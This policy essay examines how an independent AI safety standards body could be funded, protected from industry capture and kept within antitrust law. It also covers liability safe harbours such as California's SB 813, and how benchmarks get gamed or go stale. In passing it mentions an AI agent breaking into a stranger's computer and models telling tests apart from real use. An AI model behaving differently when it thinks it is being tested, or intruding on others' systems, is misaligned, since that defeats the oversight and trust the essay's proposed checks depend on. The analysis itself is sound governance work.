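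Regulators also tend to write rules around current technology. Lawmakers wrote the first draft of the EU's AI Act on the assumption that each system would have a particular use, and had to rework it after ChatGPT appeared. Under the final Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ calculations. A California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a similar threshold at 10²⁶. Within months of the veto, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less computing.

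Gadinis (2026) makes a newer argument, about political control, in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. He writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the president since the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. A new AI regulator would therefore struggle to resist a White House that wanted a favoured company's model released.

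Mueller and Yoo also think competition improves standards. Many people once expected Bluetooth to connect devices to local networks, but users preferred Wi-Fi because it was faster and had a longer range. This comparison doesn't carry over well to safety, because a developer that chooses a lax safety standard saves money while other people bear the risk, whereas users who choose a slow wireless standard have to put up with it themselves.

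Mueller and Yoo accept that firms may gain little from some standards, such as those on discrimination. They expect the threat of regulation, existing liability law and public anger to keep companies honest. The threat of regulation is weaker under a president who opposes federal legislation, although several states have begun to act. Private committees can also be slow, as the EU found with its AI standards.

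Their history of the internet offers better support for a body that maintains tools. In the 1980s, ISO designed a complete set of network standards in advance, with support from many governments. A rival group, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), approved a standard only after engineers had shown it worked in practice. The IETF's protocols now run the internet, while ISO's proved too complicated. If a safety standard came with working software, developers would find impractical requirements early.

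### Capture, and what happens in committees

A standards body is captured when it serves the firms it should check rather than the public. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that industry-led standards lack credibility and can undermine better efforts, because a weak audit makes a company look safer than it is. They propose an independent board to keep audit standards up to date.

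Companies can capture a standards committee without bribery because they usually know more than anyone else on it about what a technical choice will do. Suppose a draft defines an incident as "confirmed harm to a customer". That would leave out a case where an AI agent broke into a stranger's computer and did no damage. A consumer group with one overworked volunteer might not notice the gap, because the definition sounds reasonable.

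Mueller and Yoo reply that companies also capture regulators. They cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal communications with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did. They add that chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and app makers want different things, so no single interest controls the standards body. Their interests do differ on many questions, but all of these firms would probably prefer a cheap test to an expensive one.

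The best evidence about influence inside committees comes from internet and mobile phone standards. Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) found that standard setting at the Internet Engineering Task Force slowed between 1993 and 2003, and linked this to conflicts over money as the internet became commercial. Frontier AI companies have even more at stake, so they are likely to have long arguments.

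A proposer's reputation also affects how much attention a proposal gets. In *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), Simcoe and David Waguespack used a quirk of the IETF's email announcements, which sometimes replaced authors' names with "et al." when many proposals arrived at once. Proposals by well-known engineers got less attention when their names were hidden. A good proposal from an unknown charity might therefore need a well-known co-author to get noticed.

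Companies can also build influence outside the meetings. Aija Leiponen (2008) found that firms with more connections in outside industry consortia had more influence over the specifications written by the mobile phone standards group. Gina Dokko and Lori Rosenkopf (2010) found that firms could gain influence by hiring well-connected people from other companies. Counting seats is a poor test for capture, because a company with one vote may have long-standing relationships that give it influence. These studies mostly concern disputes between companies, and industry's influence could be greater where the losers are members of the public who never attend.

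### What a seat costs

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied why civil society groups stay out of standards work. The main obstacles included the time the work takes, complicated procedures, rules on who may join and the dominance of industry.

Suppose serious participation costs $150,000 a year, covering half of one expert's time and six trips. A charity with an annual budget of $600,000 would spend a quarter of it on this. A start-up with ten engineers might find the money but lose 5% of its engineering time. Both the money and the time would be negligible for Google.

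Standards bodies and governments have tried several ways to make participation easier. The IETF has no formal membership and anyone can join its email discussions, which removes the fee but not the time required. The EU pays consumer groups and trade unions to follow standards work, and NIST publishes early drafts that small organisations can comment on without joining a committee. California's utility regulator pays outside groups that make a substantial contribution to its decisions, and recovers the money from the utilities' customers. An AI body could do the same, using company fees. This approach rewards useful work, but small groups have to cover their own costs until they are paid.

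Changing the voting rules would cost less. Because consensus doesn't require unanimity, a committee can overrule a minority once it has seriously considered the objections. If civil society makes up 15% of the members, the other 85% may be enough to reach consensus. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants instead. Civil society could then block a weak test, but the companies could also block a strong one, so the rule would suit a body that already has some acceptable standards to fall back on.

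### The Council on Foreign Relations design

A seat on the committee may not help much if the companies pay everyone's salaries. About two weeks after Hassabis proposed his standards body, the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published a design that starts with how the body is funded, though the Council takes no position on it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) compares evaluators funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies of 2008, which took fees from the banks whose investments they rated.

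Nguyen and colleagues would split the work three ways:

- **Specifications** would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only neutral money would pay for them, with none from AI companies.
- **Shared test infrastructure** would be the industry's job. Companies would pay for it, perhaps through MLCommons, and lend engineers to build it.
- **Evaluations** would go to institutions with a public-interest record. RAND, for example, could supply national security expertise and the Center for Democracy & Technology knowledge of civil rights.

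Companies would commit both money and access to their models for several years, so they couldn't quietly withdraw either. The access would include models they use only internally. Results would come in three tiers: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. Allied governments and public interest groups would have reserved seats.

This would remove the most harmful conflict of interest, because a company could no longer pay the people who decide what counts as a pass. Some of the conflict would move to the test software. The companies' engineers could choose default settings that make models look less dangerous, such as a low limit on attempts. The companies could also pay for easy tests first and delay awkward ones, and a specification has little effect until someone builds the test it requires. The people who write the specifications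 should therefore have the power to set defaults and choose which tests are built first.

It isn't obvious where the neutral money would come from. Federal money depends on Congress and the White House. Some large philanthropies, including the OpenAI Foundation, own shares in AI companies, so a strict neutrality rule would exclude them. The design is also unclear about who ultimately pays the evaluators. If the companies' multi-year commitments cover the evaluators' salaries, the evaluators will know that their pay eventually depends on the companies renewing those commitments.

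Accounting has tested ways to limit companies' influence over standard-setters. A 2002 law requires public companies to pay a fee that provides much of the funding for the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body that writes American accounting rules, so no company can stop paying because it dislikes a rule. Gadinis describes a similar separation at the international accounting board, where in 2001 members became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and began to draw salaries from a foundation they didn't control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the international board's standards.

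Even well-separated boards come under political pressure. In the early 1990s, the American accounting standards board wanted companies to count employees' stock options as an expense. Many companies objected, and because they could not outvote the board, they went to Congress. In 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against the plan, and the board backed down for a decade. AI companies have at least as much access to politicians as those companies had.

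*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that companies still pay for assessments, but through a fund that would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. Each large company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. One company's contribution could equal the annual budget of NIST's center.

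Unusually good evidence supports this approach. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. An AI fund would be wise to copy the rechecks as well as the central payment.

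### When rivals write rules together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. US courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those between competitors to fix prices. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Courts usually apply this more lenient test to standards because standards can help customers, but companies can also use them to harm competitors.

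In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of a model electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its 1980 meeting, where plastic lost by four votes. The companies had followed the association's rules, but the Supreme Court held that they could still be liable.

A standards body can itself be liable. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive at a maker of boiler safety devices sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped arrange an official letter that cast doubt on the safety of a rival's product, and his company's sales staff showed the letter to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable, although it hadn't known about the scheme.

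The 2004 Act that guarantees the rule of reason to open and balanced standards organisations can also limit the damages they pay. If an organisation notifies the government of its work, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. The Act protects the organisation but not the companies that take part in it, and it doesn't cover agreements to set prices or divide up markets.

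Agreeing on how to measure hacking ability is therefore fairly safe for AI companies under antitrust law, unlike agreeing to slow down together. They can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan, but the letter doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that developers need a third party to pass safety information between them, because direct sharing could break antitrust law. Koivula and Tlaie likewise want an independent non-profit to run their fund. An intermediary helps, but *Hydrolevel* shows that companies can misuse one. A standards body should at least bar one developer's employees from ruling on another's model.

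Standards can also harm competition unintentionally. A $2 million audit would cost a company with $20 million in revenue 10% of its revenue, but a company with $20 billion only 0.01%. Large companies may then welcome a demanding standard partly because it holds back smaller rivals.

Europe's data protection law provides some evidence. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, the websites' use of suppliers fell by 15%. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the effect faded by the end of that year, except in advertising. The cost argument is therefore reasonable, but the harm may be temporary.

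Mueller and Yoo argue that clear standards can help small firms, because vague laws force them to hire consultants to work out what to do. Free test software would add to this benefit. Exempting small developers also reduces their burden, unless their customers demand the full audit anyway.

### What joining is worth

A company is more likely to join a voluntary scheme if the benefits exceed the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that joining costs $1 million a year and halves a 1% yearly chance of having to pay for a disaster. A firm that could owe $300 million would cut its expected loss from $3 million a year to $1.5 million, so it would join. A firm that could owe only $50 million would save $0.25 million a year and stay out, because the savings exceed the cost only for firms that could owe more than $200 million.

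Stronger legal protection wouldn't change the smaller firm's decision. Even if joining removed all its liability, the firm would save only $0.5 million, half the fee. Cutting the fee to $0.2 million would work better. Some small firms could also cause more damage than they can pay for. A start-up with $20 million in assets might cause $300 million of damage. Halving that risk is worth only $0.1 million a year to the start-up, although the public would gain far more.

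The example also does not specify why the chance of liability falls. It could fall because members have fewer accidents, which benefits everyone, or because they have just as many accidents but a better legal defence, in which case the larger firm's $1.5 million is a loss to its victims. A good scheme would tie legal protection to measures that prevent harm.

### Ball's plan and the bills that followed

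Ball proposed one of the most generous incentives. A government commission would license several competing private bodies to certify developers that volunteered. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability (having to compensate people they have wrongfully harmed) when customers misused their models. They would still be liable for their own use of a model, and would lose the protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

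Ball compares AI developers to telephone companies, which aren't liable for fraud just because the fraudster used a phone. The comparison has limits, because a phone company can't train its network to refuse to help with fraud, while an AI developer can do something close to that. Ball also considers lawsuits an inefficient way to set safety rules. Judges and juries have no particular expertise in AI, and only about half the money from tort cases reaches victims.

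Competing certifiers might attract clients by being lenient. Ball proposes letting the commission revoke a careless certifier's licence, which would end the protection of all its clients, so developers would have a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But if one certifier covered most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose many companies that had done nothing wrong, so the commission might be reluctant to do it.

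Evidence from credit ratings supports the worry about leniency. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third large agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings became more favourable and worse at predicting default. Ball's commission would therefore need to do its own spot checks rather than wait for a disaster to expose a careless certifier.

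A similar plan reached the California legislature in 2025 as SB 813. Fathom, a non-profit that hoped to become a certifier, sponsored the bill. Ball was a fellow there. The first version would have protected the makers and users of a certified AI product from claims over injuries and property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gave the example of a company that puts certified self-driving cars on the road despite noticing serious safety problems. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not have sued.

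The bill's author agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption. A court would have assumed that a certified developer took proper care unless the other side produced evidence that it hadn't. The bill stalled that year anyway, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to return with a different kind of legal protection.

California enacted a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Courts could probably have considered an audit already, as consumer lawyers pointed out the year before. If such evidence reduced the larger firm's yearly risk from 1% to 0.9%, the firm would save $0.3 million, well below the $1 million fee. Developers will need another reason to join, such as customers who ask for an audit.

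The law also lets verifiers take payment from the companies they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result. Companies therefore can't make payment conditional on a favorable report, but verifiers still have a reason to be lenient, because a strict report could lose them next year's contract. A companion law requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029. OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade group warned of a separate Californian regime, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

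Other lawmakers have opted for mandatory audits. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that an Illinois law of July 2026 requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft in June under which NIST's center would license the verifiers. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a verifier would alert the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states if a system broke the rules or posed an imminent threat. IAPP's *A view from DC* adds that audits would take place twice a year.

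| Proposal or law | Is it compulsory? | Legal benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's plan (2025) | No | Developers protected from claims over customers' misuse |
| SB 813, first version (2025) | No | Near-total immunity for certified products |
| SB 813, as amended in 2025 | No | Court presumes the developer took proper care |
| SB 813, as signed (2026) | No | Audit counts as evidence |
| Illinois law (2026) | For major frontier developers | None reported |
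| Obernolte–Trahan draft (2026) | For large developers | Verifiers, rather than developers, get a liability shield |

The shield for verifiers would make it easier to find firms willing to do the work, since one mistaken report could otherwise bankrupt them. It would also remove one of their reasons to be careful. A cap on damages would be a better compromise, because a careless verifier would still have to pay something.

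The SAFETY Act of 2002 shows that liability protection can attract companies. It lets the Department of Homeland Security approve anti-terrorism products and services, which limits what their sellers may owe after an attack. Hundreds have obtained approval. The casino company MGM Resorts invoked the Act in 2018 against victims of the Las Vegas concert shooting, because the concert's security firm had approval. MGM later settled for up to $800 million, so the courts didn't decide whether the protection applied.

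For the few largest developers, requiring adoption is simpler than offering a safe harbour, which gives them legal protection in exchange for something the public needs anyway. For smaller developers, low fees and free tools would probably increase adoption more than either approach.

### Tuning models to known tests

The more widely developers use a common toolkit, the more they gain from scoring well on its tests. They can raise their scores without improving safety or even training on the test questions. Suppose a company makes 20 versions of a model, each of which would refuse 80% of dangerous requests in the long run. On a 200-question test, their scores will differ by chance, and the best will typically be about 85%. If the company reports only that score, that version will appear about five points safer than it is.

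Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model versions before it released Llama 4. Manheim and colleagues note that a company with access to a test's questions can also bias its results by choosing among models, even if it never trains on the test. They cite FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for which OpenAI had the questions and many of the answers.

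Researchers can measure the effect by writing a new test that closely resembles the old one. Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for a popular set of school mathematics problems, and some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, though the most advanced models showed little sign of the problem. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reported that the accuracy of image recognition models fell by 11 to 14 points on new pictures, but their ranking hardly changed. A stable ranking is reassuring for a buyer who wants the best model, but less so for a safety body with a fixed pass mark, because every model could pass the old test and fail the new one.

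Secret questions are the usual defence, but developers can still learn from repeated scores. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a partial solution in *The Ladder* (2015). The organiser reports a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. With a one-point margin, a developer whose best score is 80 would still see 80 if its next model scored 80.4, so it couldn't improve its score through dozens of tiny adjustments. For safety tests, the body would also need to record the lower scores, since it matters when a model gets worse.

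Another defence is to test a model only on questions that appeared after its training. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark from 2024, makes this possible by collecting new problems from coding contests and recording their dates. LiveCodeBench found that some DeepSeek models did much worse on problems published after the models' release month, which suggests that they had seen some of the older ones. Safety tests have no similar supply of new questions, so somebody has to pay people to write them.

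Models may also recognise a test by its style. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real conversations far better than chance, though not as well as people. A common toolkit could make tests easier to recognise by giving them all the same format. Testers can base their questions on real conversations, but they should also compare the results with how the model behaves after release.

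### Shared blind spots and old tests

Suppose every developer uses one classifier that misses 10% of dangerous requests. Adding a second classifier with the same error rate would cut this to 1% if the two made mistakes independently. If the second missed half of what the first missed, 5% would still get through.

Independence is hard to achieve. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than chance would predict, because different programmers found the same parts difficult. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the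 time.

A second tool is therefore still useful, but less useful than it appears, especially if both rely on similar language models. A standards body could get more variety by using a common format for results and letting evaluators choose their own methods. It could also pay outsiders for each dangerous case they find that the shared tool misses. These cases would show where the tool is weak, which an average score can't.

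Tests also go out of date when people find new uses for a model. Manheim and colleagues give the example of AutoGPT, a 2023 program that combined several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Developers had assumed that models that only produced text couldn't do this, so their audits hadn't tested for it. A model can also become more dangerous without changing, if someone releases a better protein-design tool that it can use.

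Nguyen and colleagues therefore want the body to certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single score, and to admit that its early results are provisional. Manheim and colleagues also want auditors to examine how a company builds its models, as inspectors do with medicines. This makes sense because a process can stay useful longer than a test. But even good inspectors can miss problems, as INPO's did at Davis-Besse, and a company can follow every procedure and still produce a dangerous model.

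The body will need both kinds of check. It could make every test expire after a set period, perhaps six months, after which a pass no longer counts unless the testers confirm that the test still finds known problems. They could confirm this by running the test on a model they have deliberately made unsafe. If that model passes, the test needs replacing, even if it has not expired.
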